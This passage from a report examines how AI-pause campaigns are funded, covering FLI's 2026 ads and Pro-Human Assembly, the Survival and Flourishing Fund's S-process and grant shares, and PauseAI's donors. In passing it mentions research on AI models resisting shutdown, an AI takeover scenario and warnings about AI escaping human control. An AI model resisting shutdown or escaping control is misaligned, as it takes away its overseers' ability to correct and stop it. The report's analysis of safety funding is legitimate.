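These figures are high, but they depend heavily on the wording. Respondents chose between pairs of opposing statements, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the results, and few people will choose a statement against human control of AI. Respondents also didn't have to weigh the principles against drawbacks such as slower growth or a Chinese lead. The poll cannot show that the declaration changed anyone's mind, because FLI had not published it yet.

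### The advertising campaign

FLI launched its advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, on 9 February 2026 in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The budget of up to $8 million is well above FLI's total spending on marketing and communications in 2025. The campaign announcement, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026), promised an initial investment of between six and seven figures in each state and noted that several of the states were considering new AI laws.

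Cardinal & Pine, a local news site, reported that North Carolina's share was $1.2 million, for television, streaming and online ads. That is about 11 cents per resident, but more than two and a half times the total spending in FLI's federal lobbying filings.

The two ads, "Hands" and "Wisdom", show children reading and riding bikes, farmers running their hands over wheat, and carpenters at work. The narrator says that tools have always made people stronger and faster but never replaced them, and that a machine cannot "teach a son right from wrong". The quoted lines do not mention superintelligence or human extinction. Aguirre was much blunter with Cardinal & Pine, comparing the threat to a freight train and giving the world "a year or two" to get control of it.

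The choice of subjects fits what campaigners know about public opinion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people rank existential risk lowest among their worries about AI, below job losses and harm to relationships. This gives an advertiser who wants support for AI regulation good reason to talk about work and children. But viewers may come to support rules on chatbots and jobs without caring about the risk that FLI most wants to prevent.

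Tax law also gives FLI a reason to keep its message general. Under the fixed limits, a large charity can spend up to $250,000 a year on grassroots lobbying. The North Carolina ads alone cost nearly five times that, but they normally do not count towards the limit as long as they don't support or oppose a specific bill.

Neither FLI nor Cardinal & Pine reports how many people saw the ads or whether the ads changed anyone's opinion. FLI could have tested for a change in opinion fairly cheaply by polling before and after the campaign, both in the five states and in similar states without ads. The February poll does not measure the ads' effect, since it was national and took place less than two weeks after the ads began.

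### The Pro-Human Assembly and the midterm elections

On 15 September 2026 FLI brought the coalition to Washington for a day-long Pro-Human Assembly. FLI counts more than 650 participants, while newspapers reported several hundred. The main speakers were Bannon and Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. The programme also included the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, religious leaders, and parents of children who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. They wanted to persuade Congress to act faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026).

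Sanders and Bannon agreed that AI companies had too much power but wanted different remedies. Sanders urged Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI. Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology first and regulate AI at home afterwards. His approach is a serious problem for anyone who wants a global halt, because a treaty would need China's cooperation. Bannon also preferred executive action to legislation, which he expected to be complicated and slow.

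The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The Assembly was one of several events that might have influenced her. A former Anthropic researcher had just publicly warned about AI escaping human control, and leaders at Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown over the preceding weekend. The Assembly also did not produce the best-known bill on the subject, since Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced their plan to ban superintelligence almost two weeks earlier.

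Shepard and Birnbaum (2026), in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*, saw no prospect that Congress would act soon on the wider risks of AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States and that companies should police safety themselves. The House did have an AI-related bill ready for a vote that week, but it was meant to protect households from higher electricity prices caused by data centres.

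FLI claimed a bigger success after the midterm elections in November. In *Statement*, its head of US policy, Michael Kleinman (2026), declared that the pro-human movement was winning and that voters in Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI. He named no candidates and gave no results. To support the claim, FLI would have to show that these candidates did better than similar ones who took other positions on AI, and that AI mattered to the people who voted for them. Even then, it would be hard to credit FLI, because as a charity it could not campaign for any candidate.

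### Would FLI's proposals protect the largest companies?

Critics have argued since 2023 that FLI's campaigns help the companies it wants to restrain. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work FLI cited in the pause letter, said the letter promoted "a narrative on AI that benefits the supporters of FLI", according to The Daily Perspective. Her concern had some basis, since Musk had given FLI $10 million in 2015 and signed the letter in the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

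Part of this criticism is that politicians who spend their time on a hypothetical superintelligence may neglect biased algorithms, surveillance and the market power of a few companies. Emily Bender, who wrote the cited paper with Mitchell and others, still objects to FLI's focus. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a May 2026 episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) attacked Sanders for hosting a panel on existential risk with Tegmark. The objection fits the 2023 letter better than it fits FLI's recent campaigns, most of which are about jobs, children and corporate power.

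The economic version of the argument is harder to dismiss. A pause on models above a certain level would stop competitors from overtaking whoever was ahead when it began, which in March 2023 was OpenAI. Safety rules can also favour large companies because many of the costs of complying with them are fixed. A company with billions in revenue can pay for testing, lawyers and audits that would ruin a start-up. Aguirre wants governments to treat AI companies as they treat drug companies, with outside testing before release. Drug trials are so expensive that small firms often sell their discoveries to large ones or partner with them.

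FLI's declaration partly answers the charge that regulation would protect AI companies. It includes principles against AI monopolies, government bailouts and undue company influence over regulation. FLI also kept the industry out of the New Orleans meeting so that companies could not shape the text. FLI and Sanders point out that technology companies are funding super PACs that oppose AI regulation, which would make little sense if the companies expected the rules to protect them.

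That reply is convincing on superintelligence, because a ban would fall first on the few companies closest to building it and would take away the product their investors are paying for. It is less convincing on testing and liability. A principle against monopolies does not lower the cost of complying with the other principles, and large companies may oppose a rule that hurts them even if it hurts their smaller rivals more. Legislators can deal with this by exempting small developers or applying the strictest rules only above a certain level of computing power. The 2023 letter set a similar threshold at GPT-4, but the declaration would require testing of all chatbots before release, whatever the size of the company.

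## How does the Survival and Flourishing Fund decide, and how much of its money goes to advocacy?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund" because it only organises its donors' giving. It began in 2019 with about $2 million from Tallinn, passed on by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers. Andrew Critch, a mathematician who co-founded the charity, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped develop the S-process, the fund's unusual way of dividing money.

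Tallinn has been the main donor ever since. Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave about $250,000 in each of four rounds in 2020 and 2021. SFF awarded FLI $510,000 over two rounds in 2020, about as much as FLI received in total contributions that year, though some of the money may have arrived in 2021. After Buterin's gift, FLI became a donor too, funding about $1.5 million of SFF's grants in late 2023 and $1 million in 2024.

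The totals up to 2025, about $152 million in all, come from SFF's home page, as copied in Longterm Wiki's *Survival and Flourishing Fund*. The 2026 figure covers only that year's Main Round.

| Year | Gifts and grants |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $2 million |
| 2020 | $5 million |
| 2021 | $20 million |
| 2022 | $16 million |
| 2023 | $33 million |
| 2024 | $41 million |
| 2025 | $35 million |
| 2026 (Main Round) | $63.6 million |

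The 2023 figure seems to leave out $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose results SFF announced with its own at Tallinn's request, according to *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Tallinn was the largest donor to both SFF and Lightspeed. For 2026, SFF also planned three smaller rounds of $2 million to $4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The Main Round alone was more than twice the $30 million that the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* had forecast from SFF for the whole year.

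### How the S-process works

The S in S-process stands for simulation. Each round has a panel of evaluators, whom the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls Recommenders. SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists six, and there were twelve in 2025. Each Recommender tells the software how much good they think each applicant would do with another dollar, and how quickly that value falls as the applicant gets more. Economists call this a marginal utility function. A Recommender might think that a small group's first $100,000 is extremely valuable because it pays the founder's salary, but that anything beyond $300,000 would be wasted. The Recommenders discuss the applications and revise their numbers as the round goes on.

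The donor fills in similar numbers about the Recommenders, stating how valuable it would be to let each one direct another dollar and how quickly that value falls as the person directs more. The software uses both sets of numbers to simulate many ways of delegating the budget and calculates a sum for each applicant. The donor can adjust the results before they become final.

A small example shows why this matters for unpopular causes. Suppose a donor has $1 million and two Recommenders, Ana and Ben. Three groups have applied: a laboratory, a think tank and a protest group. None of them can use more than $500,000. Ana and Ben rate the value of each $250,000 as follows:

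| | Laboratory | Think tank | Protest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, first $250,000 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Ana, next $250,000 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben, first $250,000 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Ben, next $250,000 | 4 | 5 | 8 |

In a simplified version of the S-process, a donor who trusts them equally lets them take turns directing $250,000, and each picks the best remaining use by his or her own ratings:

1. Ana funds the laboratory, which she rates at 10.
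2. Ben funds the protest group, which he rates at 9.
3. Ana funds the think tank. She rates its first $250,000 at 9 and the laboratory's second at 7.
4. Ben gives the protest group its second $250,000, which he rates at 8, well above anything else still on offer.

The protest group ends up with $500,000, half the budget, although Ana thinks it is almost worthless. The laboratory and the think tank get $250,000 each.

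If a committee averaged the two sets of ratings instead, the protest group would get nothing. Its average rating is 5 for its first $250,000. The laboratory and the think tank both average more than that even for their second $250,000, so they would split the whole $1 million. A committee in which every member had a veto would also turn the protest group down.

The donor's trust in each Recommender matters as much as the ratings do. If the donor trusted Ana enough to let her direct $750,000, Ana would add a second $250,000 for the laboratory, Ben would have only one turn, and the protest group would get half as much.

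The real software works in much smaller steps. It also includes an artificial evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which uses the average of everyone's ratings, so applicants with broad but mild support can get funding too. In 2025 this evaluator directed about a tenth of the money.

The method may also help explain why SFF's rounds often exceed its estimates. A donor with the Recommenders' numbers can see what another million dollars would buy, and can decide to spend it if the next grants still look good. SFF expected to distribute about $10 million in the first half of 2023 and distributed $21 million. Its estimate for the 2026 Main Round was $14 million to $28 million.

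### Enthusiasm and consensus in the 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down each grant, so readers can check how this works in practice. Tallinn was the only donor. The panel had a Main Track of six Recommenders and two smaller tracks of three each, the Freedom Track and the Fairness Track. Recommenders in every track could fund applications on any subject, so the track names are a little misleading. The Freedom Track's Recommenders directed $14 million, but applications aimed only at freedom received $1.1 million.

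The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received one of the largest recommendations, $1.607 million. By then its staff had largely moved from technical research to publicly advocating an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Of the total, $1.561 million came from the Freedom Track and only $46,000 from the Main Track. Encode, an advocacy group that began as a student movement and campaigns for AI laws, likewise got $504,000 from the Freedom Track and only $12,000 from the Main Track. The Fairness Track and the average evaluator gave neither group anything.

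MIRI is a weaker example than it looks, however, because two of the six Main Track Recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run it and presumably could not recommend money for it. Encode is a better example, because none of the named Main Track Recommenders works for it. For both groups, though, a low figure doesn't prove that the other Recommenders disliked the group. They state the value of the next dollar, which is lower when somebody else has already met most of a group's needs.

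The strongest evidence is that 30 of the round's 88 recommendations came entirely from a single track. These included $754,000 for SecureBio, a biosecurity group that only the Main Track supported. The method therefore favours any applicant with a determined backer, not campaigners in particular. SFF says in its announcement that the process is meant to fund things that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund".

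Recommenders can publicly object to a grant, but they cannot veto it. At least two of them disowned the $667,000 recommendation for Ovelle Bio, a fertility company, but it still went ahead. Nobody publicly objected to the money for MIRI or Encode.

The donor's trust also had a large effect. The Freedom Track directed about $4.7 million per Recommender, the Main Track $2.5 million and the Fairness Track $0.6 million. SFF had expected the Freedom Track to direct $2 million to $4 million in total. Two of the Freedom Track's three Recommenders are publicly named: the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI ethics specialist Nell Watson. Both had served in that track the year before, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024).

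### Speculation grants, matching pledges and the Initiative Committee

An S-process round takes six to eight months, which is a long wait for a small group, so SFF also makes speculation grants. Tallinn or an SFF adviser chooses people, called Speculators, who can approve requests quickly. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval.

A speculation grant is an advance on whatever the round later recommends. If the Recommenders recommend a larger sum, SFF subtracts the speculation grant from it. If they recommend a smaller one, the group keeps the speculation grant and gets nothing more. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety had already received $433,911 when the round recommended $289,000, so it kept about $145,000 more than the recommended amount. Across the round, these differences cost Tallinn about $590,000.

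Speculators also have a large say in which applications Recommenders evaluate. An applicant needs a speculation grant to be sure of a place in the round. Recommenders can add an application without one, but more than 95 percent of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had one, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A campaign group therefore usually needs one sympathetic Speculator to enter the round, and then one enthusiastic Recommender to get a large grant.

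Matching pledges, which SFF introduced in 2025, depend on what a group raises elsewhere. The applicant chooses a deadline and a rate between 0.25 and 4, which is the number of dollars the donor will add for each dollar from outside. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose 0.25, so it had to raise about $2.8 million to collect its full pledge of $696,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose 3, so it needed $90,000 to collect $270,000.

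Applicants who accept a matching pledge instead of an ordinary grant get a boost in the S-process, because the software includes the good that the outside money would do. A lower matching rate should bring a larger boost, since the applicant must raise more outside money, but it also makes the pledge harder to collect. The boost is too large if the outside donors would have given anyway.

About $9.7 million of the $34.33 million in the 2025 round was in matching pledges, including all of MIRI's $1.607 million, according to SFF's grant list. MIRI chose a matching rate of 1 and a deadline at the end of the year. Even with a Recommender who strongly supported it, MIRI had to raise a dollar from other donors for each dollar it received from Tallinn.

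SFF's Initiative Committee, made up of Tallinn, SFF's advisers and two to five anonymous voters, looks for grants to make instead of taking applications. It awarded about $17 million in 2024, including $4 million to Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. It also gave $1 million to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which lobbies for AI laws, and $1.2 million to an AI safety project at HitRecord, the media company of Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who later appeared at FLI's Pro-Human Assembly. SFF lists no Initiative Committee grants for 2025 or 2026.

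### How much goes to public advocacy?

SFF does not sort its grants by tactic. Nearly all of them are for general support, so a grant can only be classified by what the recipient mainly does. The table below uses this rule:

- **Public advocacy** covers groups that mainly try to persuade or mobilise the public in order to restrict AI.
- **Expert policy** covers groups that mainly study policy, advise officials or companies, draft laws or do legal work.
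- **Research and other work** covers everything else, including technical research, training, forecasting, journalism, biosecurity and life extension.

Some groups do a lot of public persuasion alongside research or policy work. Reasonable people would disagree about how to classify these groups, so they have their own row in the table. Matching pledges count in full, whether or not the group collects them.

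| | 2025 round | Share | 2026 Main Round | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and other work | $16.8 million | 49% | $45.2 million | 72% |
| Expert policy | $8.8 million | 26% | $12.1 million | 19% |
| Borderline | $6.6 million | 19% | $4.2 million | 7% |
| Public advocacy | $2.1 million | 6% | $1.6 million | 2% |
| Total | $34.3 million | 100% | $63.1 million | 100% |

The 2026 grants on SFF's list add up to $0.5 million less than the $63.64 million it announced. The difference probably comes from speculation grants that exceeded the final recommendations, as in 2025.

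MIRI and Encode are the only groups in the bottom row for 2025. In 2026, almost all the money in that row went to PauseAI Global, which received $1.5 million. PauseAI's German branch, the Seismic Foundation and Humans in Control received small sums.

Six groups were borderline in 2025:

- The AI Policy Institute ($1.635 million) commissions opinion polls about AI and uses them to persuade politicians and journalists that voters want regulation.
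- The AI Futures Project ($2.035 million) makes forecasts. It is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of AI takeover that reached a large public.
- Palisade Research ($1.133 million) runs experiments on dangerous AI behaviour, such as models resisting being shut down, and works hard to publicise the results.
- The Center for Humane Technology ($468,000) criticises technology companies through podcasts, films and policy work.
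- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund ($772,000) lobbies legislators directly but also campaigns in public.
- The Civic AI Security Program ($600,000) builds demonstrations that let officials and ordinary people see what AI can do.

The AI Futures Project, Palisade and the Civic AI Security Program received money again in 2026. They were joined by two other borderline groups, the Institute for Family Studies (a conservative think tank) and Good Ancestors Policy in Australia.

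Public advocacy therefore received between 6 and 26 percent of the 2025 round and between 2 and 9 percent of the 2026 Main Round. The best estimates are about 15 percent for 2025 and 4 percent for 2026. These estimates include all the borderline groups except the AI Futures Project, Palisade and the Civic AI Security Program, which are classed as research and education because their influence depends on the quality of their forecasts, experiments and demonstrations.

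Advocacy's share of the 2025 round is slightly higher when measured against AI funding alone. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an EA Forum post, puts AI funding at about $29 million, of which advocacy received between 7 and 30 percent. Whether journalism counts as advocacy is also a matter of judgement. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism received about $800,000 in each round, and counting it would add two percentage points in 2025 and one in 2026. But it trains and funds reporters, who may well write stories that campaigners dislike.

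By any of these counts, SFF mainly funds research and expert policy work. Campaigners have a realistic chance of a large grant from SFF, unlike from Coefficient Giving, partly because of the S-process. The average evaluator in the 2025 round, a rough guide to what a more conventional panel would have done, gave nothing to MIRI or Encode but gave about 19 percent of its money to the six borderline groups, the same share as in the round as a whole. The S-process thus seems to have made the most difference for open campaigners, since groups that combined campaigning with research or policy work had broad enough support to do well under either method.

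The fall between the two rounds happened even though the total nearly doubled. Five groups account for the fall: MIRI, Encode, the AI Policy Institute, the Center for Humane Technology and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Together they received $5.0 million in 2025, and none appears as a grantee in the 2026 Main Round. SFF's list does not show whether they applied. They may have found money elsewhere, or the 2026 Recommenders may have liked them less.

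The fall in funding for clear-cut advocacy groups is also smaller than it looks. In 2025, three-quarters of their money was a matching pledge to MIRI, and only Encode's $516,000 was unconditional. In 2026, all $1.6 million was unconditional.

### Dustin Moskovitz joins the 2026 round

When SFF opened the 2026 round, it named Tallinn as the only donor. The final list also names Moskovitz as co-funder of 70 of the 115 grants.

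SFF's list gives two sums for each shared grant but doesn't label them. The list names Tallinn first and Moskovitz second, so the first sum is almost certainly Tallinn's and the second Moskovitz's. Matching pledges support this reading, because they appear in many grants that Tallinn funded alone and, in shared grants, always go with the first sum. So does a 2024 round on hardware that could enforce rules on AI chips, which Tallinn, FLI and the investor Blake Borgeson funded together. If the sums in that round follow the order of the names, FLI gave exactly $1,000,000 and Borgeson exactly $400,000, which look like budgets set in advance.

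On this reading, Moskovitz gave $29.0 million, while Tallinn gave $25.1 million and pledged another $9.0 million in matching funds. Tallinn's total of $34.1 million is nearly the same as in 2025, so Moskovitz's money accounts for almost all of the round's growth and does not seem to have displaced Tallinn's.

The two donors' money went to much the same mix of work:

| 2026 Main Round | Tallinn | Share | Moskovitz | Share |
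|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and other work | $23.8 million | 70% | $21.4 million | 74% |
| Expert policy | $6.8 million | 20% | $5.3 million | 18% |
| Borderline | $2.3 million | 7% | $1.9 million | 6% |
| Public advocacy | $1.1 million | 3% | $0.5 million | 2% |

Moskovitz's largest grant was $3.0 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. He gave more than $1 million each to the Effective Institutions Project, the AI Alignment Foundation, Palisade Research, the Oxford China Policy Lab and the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation. His only grant to a pause group was $480,000 for PauseAI Global, about a quarter of what two life-extension groups received from him.

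Moskovitz and Tallinn gave some groups very different amounts. Moskovitz gave the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation $1,168,000, while Tallinn gave it $1,000 and a matching pledge. At the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, Moskovitz paid only $3,000 of a package worth more than $1 million. Such differences would arise if the donors trusted the Recommenders to different degrees, as SFF allowed in its 2019 round. Moskovitz may also have ruled some groups out. He gave nothing to the AI Futures Project or to METR, which measures what AI systems can do and was one of Tallinn's largest grantees.

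Avoiding groups that Coefficient Giving already supports cannot be the whole explanation. Coefficient Giving supports both the Centre for the Governance of AI and Epoch AI, yet the Centre got nothing from Moskovitz while Epoch AI got $542,000.

SFF's list gives no reason for Moskovitz's entry and does not show how he paid. It names him personally and does not mention Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, but this doesn't settle how he paid, because the list also names Tallinn personally for money he gave through donor-advised funds. Moskovitz sat on the board of Coefficient Giving when it was called Open Philanthropy, according to Open Philanthropy's *Dustin Moskovitz*. But SFF's Recommenders evaluated these applications, so his grant to PauseAI Global is not evidence that Coefficient Giving's staff have changed their minds about a pause.

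SFF had been looking for more donors. It warns applicants that it may share their applications with other potential funders. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists SFF's recommendations for funding beyond what Tallinn was giving. A new donor can easily join with a large sum because they can use the Recommenders' ratings without hiring anyone to investigate applicants. Moskovitz's $29 million is less than 3 percent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

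## Who pays for the pause groups?

FLI had supplied 59 percent of all the money PauseAI Global had received by December 2025, and the donors the group did not name had supplied at most about 8 percent in total. The pause groups look as if they live on small donations because volunteers do most of the work and the groups raise money in public through crowdfunding pages, holiday appeals and a merchandise shop.

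### PauseAI Global's donors

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 as a server on the chat platform Discord, while also running a company. It became a Dutch foundation in February 2024 and now has national groups in more than 15 countries. It usually goes by the name PauseAI Global, to tell it apart from PauseAI US, which is a separate organisation. Its funding page listed about €715,000 received from 2023 to December 2025:

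| Donor | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | €423,000 | 59% |
| Greg Colbourn, an individual donor | €95,000 | 13% |
| Conjointly, a market research company | €83,000 | 12% |
| Lightspeed Grants | €46,000 | 6% |
| SFF | €9,500 | 1% |
| Everyone else | up to €58,500 | 8% |

The last row is what remains after subtracting the named donors' contributions. It comes to less than €2,000 a month and is an upper limit on what small donors gave, because it may include a few larger gifts.

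The meme coins that built FLI's endowment therefore also paid for most of PauseAI Global's first three years. The sum was only about 1 percent of what FLI spent in 2025. Tallinn was a minor donor before 2026. He was the largest donor to Lightspeed Grants but not the only one, so he gave at most €55,500 through Lightspeed and SFF together. Colbourn and Conjointly together supplied a quarter of the total, at least three times as much as everyone in the last row combined.

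These figures come from the group's own list, not audited accounts. The foundation's unusually long first bookkeeping year ran from 13 February 2024 to 31 December 2025, and PauseAI promised an annual report within six months of its end.

The list also leaves out in-kind support. PauseAI's roadmap lists as an achievement a Google grant of $10,000 a month for online advertising. Google is a company PauseAI wants to stop, but it gives free search advertising to many nonprofits, so the grant is no sign that it supports a pause. If the group used the full allowance, it received $120,000 of advertising a year, nearly twice what the unnamed donors gave in about three years.

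### PauseAI US and one bitcoin

Small donors mattered more at the start of PauseAI US, when gifts of about $400 to $10,000 funded Holly Elmore's first months of organising. Elmore was in effect a donor too, because she did not receive the salary she was owed from before the organisation formally existed, later went without more pay when money was short, and gave back part of what she did earn.

By 2024 the group was relying on larger funders. It had received several speculation grants from SFF and expected more from the main round, but the Recommenders gave it nothing. In an appeal that November, PauseAI US (2024) said its money would last only until the end of the year and asked for $150,000 to continue until mid-2025. Salaries for its three employees, at $260,000 a year, made up most of its costs.

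The appeal raised $100,000 in twelve gifts, according to the ledger on the *PauseAI US* page of Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for charitable projects. Colbourn gave $90,000 and urged other people with fortunes of at least seven figures to give similar amounts. The other eleven gifts totalled $10,000, enough to run the organisation for about twelve days. Each was between $50 and $5,000, and six were $400 or less.

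Colbourn gave one bitcoin. He reckoned that giving it through Manifund, and so avoiding British capital gains tax, let him donate about 32 percent more. That fits the 24 percent rate Britain had just introduced. If he had bought the coin for almost nothing, selling it would have left him £76 of every £100 to give after tax, and £100 is about 32 percent more than £76.

PauseAI US took in $288,319 in 2024 and spent $249,095, according to its tax return on Siviq. If that income includes Colbourn's gift, he supplied 31 percent of it. The group ended the year with net assets of $39,224 after debts of $79,240, which may include some of Elmore's unpaid salary. Public copies of these returns normally leave out donors' names, so the return does not show who gave the rest.

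FLI has since become a large donor to the pause groups too. Its *PauseAI US* (2026) page, published in May, lists a $200,000 grant to raise public awareness and build community engagement, equal to about 80 percent of what PauseAI US spent in 2024.

### What small gifts paid for

PauseAI Global used some of its money to turn occasional volunteers into regular ones. In its holiday appeal for 2026, PauseAI asked for €21,000 to pay at least ten volunteers €175 a month for a year. The stipend is far below a wage, but it is meant to let people who could otherwise spare only a few hours at weekends spend more time running a local chapter or meeting policymakers.

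The group also gives microgrants, which are one-off payments, typically of less than €2,000, for projects such as renting a venue, making a video or testing a message in a survey. A volunteer who wants one must sign an agreement, promise specific results and report back within a month of finishing. Anyone who fails to deliver can't get a second grant. PauseAI excludes ongoing work so that the programme doesn't become a way of paying informal staff. By the time of its roadmap, the group had given out more than €40,000 in microgrants.

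Both programmes suit small donors, who can see that €175 pays for a month of someone's time. But the microgrants come out of PauseAI Global's general budget, most of which came from FLI. A small gift made for a particular volunteer may also free other money for software or salaries. So although small donors could have paid for these programmes, it is less accurate to say that they did.

PauseAI US spends its money differently. In a Manifund comment, Elmore argued that relying on volunteers as leaders was poor planning by PauseAI Global, which had no full-time employees at the time. She preferred to hire employees to coordinate volunteers for protests and lobbying. An average salary at PauseAI US cost about as much as 35 to 40 stipends for a year. The stipends reach more people and countries, but an employee can work full time on tasks such as learning which congressional offices to visit.

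Small gifts have also paid for tools at PauseAI US. In one appeal, on the Every.org donation page *PauseAI US*, the group asks for $10,000 for two years of software that would help supporters call their representatives and would record the calls. The group had been tracking calls with a Google form, and people got lost between the steps. Nine supporters had given $6,375, an average of about $700.

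PauseAI France is the strongest evidence that small donors can support a pause group. It has more than a hundred paying members and employs its own staff, and PauseAI calls it its first self-sustaining chapter. Membership fees are steadier than appeals because members pay every year, whether or not the organisation is in trouble. But the membership is still small, and the group has not said what share of salaries the fees cover.

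### How the groups raise small gifts

Several of the methods depend on a larger donor or an existing community. For the holiday appeal, donors PauseAI did not name promised to match contributions until Christmas. If they matched every euro, small donors had to give only half of the €21,000. In the donation election that the Effective Altruism Forum has held at the end of the year, users can pay into a shared fund and vote on which charities receive it. PauseAI US posted its 2024 appeal on the same forum, during a week when charities explained what they would do with extra money.

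Crowdfunding pages can also protect donors from paying for a project that never happens. Manifund returns pledges if a project misses its minimum goal or does not get approval. This makes a small gift less risky when an organisation might close anyway.

Transaction fees take a larger share of small gifts. PauseAI recommends bank transfers because they are probably the cheapest method. In its shop, a payment with a US credit card costs 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, which is about 6 percent of a $10 purchase and about 3 percent of a $1,000 purchase.

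PauseAI US has also stopped raising money through Manifund, a fundraising platform. It first left to save on fees, and now says it no longer works with Manifund because Manifund hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted of fraud after the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

### Tax rules and cautious institutions

A new campaign group has trouble taking large institutional grants before the tax authorities recognise it as a charity. PauseAI US used a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives gifts on a project's behalf so that donors can deduct them. Manifund was its sponsor, for a fee of 5 percent of the group's income, until PauseAI US received its own 501(c)(3) status. Individuals who do not need a deduction can give to a group that has neither a sponsor nor charitable status.

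The limits on lobbying matter more in the long run. If the standard limits had applied to PauseAI US for all of 2024, its spending would have allowed about $50,000 of lobbying, of which at most about $12,500 could be grassroots lobbying. An employee cost about $87,000 a year on average, so one person working full-time on specific bills would have exceeded the limit.

In practice the group has more room than this suggests. Much of its lobbying is for a treaty that governments are not yet negotiating, and because of that the lobbying normally falls outside the limits. The limits also apply only to spending, so a volunteer's unpaid call to a senator uses none of the allowance, though the staff time and software behind the call can count. PauseAI US asked supporters to call California legislators about SB 1047, an AI safety bill, and says 500 calls went towards stopping a federal effort to override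 state AI laws. If the group used its new calling software only for campaigns like these, the software's cost of $5,000 a year would use 40 percent of the grassroots allowance.

PauseAI US applied to set up a 501(c)(4), the PauseAI US Action Fund, to escape the limits. Small donors are well placed to fund such a group. A wealthy donor who gives to one instead of a charity loses a valuable tax deduction, but most Americans do not itemise their deductions and, before 2026, got no tax benefit from a $400 gift to either.

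Caution among institutional funders has been at least as important. Open Philanthropy told Elmore in 2023 that it would not explore a pause, and a year later SFF's Recommenders passed over PauseAI US. A reader of the 2024 appeal asked what other donors should conclude from such refusals. A funder that has studied an application may have good reasons for rejecting it, and small donors who step in could end up funding projects that better-informed funders had turned down. But if everyone defers to a few grantmakers, a blind spot they share can force a good organisation to close. SFF's feedback had not yet arrived, so donors could not tell whether it had good reasons for its decision.

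The later grants somewhat weaken the first explanation. FLI chose to fund PauseAI US, and a different panel of SFF Recommenders gave PauseAI Global a large grant. But the two organisations have different leaders and strategies, so SFF's later choice is only indirect evidence that its earlier one was a mistake.

### The cash shortages of 2026

PauseAI Global had always paid PauseAI UK's costs, about £100,000 a year. In 2026 it began turning its national chapters into separate legal entities that raise their own money, and it said it could fund the UK chapter only until the end of June.

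PauseAI UK asked its supporters for money, and in July it reported on its crowdfunding page that individuals and community members had given about £13,000 in two months. At that point it had enough money left for about three months at its lowest possible spending. If donations continued at the same rate, they would cover nearly 80 percent of the chapter's usual costs, so small donors could nearly fund an organisation of this size, with a director and a deputy director. But donations may slow, because people often give more readily in an emergency than for routine costs such as next year's salaries.

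PauseAI Global was also short of money, and warned in June that it would run out in October. It had hired a professional executive team after a change of leadership in December 2025, and it needed about $300,000 a year just to keep that team and hold two conferences. With $1 million a year, it planned to hire more organisers, start chapters in Asia and employ a fundraising director, so that losing a single grant would no longer force it to close. With $3.5 million, it would also pay for its first advertising campaigns.

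For its 2026 Main Round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $1,017,000 from Tallinn and $480,000 from Moskovitz, its new co-funder, for PauseAI Global. Tallinn also gave $38,000 to PauseAI Deutschland, the German chapter. None of this money is a matching pledge.

The $1,497,000 for PauseAI Global is about two and a half times what the group says it had spent since 2023. It would last five years on the survival budget, 18 months under the plan for $1 million a year, and about five months at $3.5 million a year. Part of it may have arrived earlier as a speculation grant, which would leave the group with less new money than the listed amount. Even so, the award was large enough to close its funding gap under either of the smaller budgets, if the money came before October.

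PauseAI Global's SFF award did not automatically close the funding gap at PauseAI UK, which has no grant of its own on SFF's list. PauseAI Global could fund the UK chapter for a year with less than a tenth of the award, but under its new structure the chapters do their own fundraising.

The award also made PauseAI Global more dependent on a few rich people. At $1.15 to the euro, it is worth about €1.3 million. Added to the €715,000 the group had already received, and leaving out any other income from 2026, it changes the shares as follows:

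| Source | Share by December 2025 | Share with the SFF award |
|---|---|---|
| Tallinn, including all Lightspeed and earlier SFF money | up to 8% | up to 47% |
| FLI | 59% | 21% |
| Moskovitz | none | 21% |
| Colbourn and Conjointly | 25% | 9% |
| Everyone else | up to 8% | up to 3% |

Moskovitz thus gave PauseAI Global about as much in one round as FLI had given in three years.

### ControlAI and Stop AI

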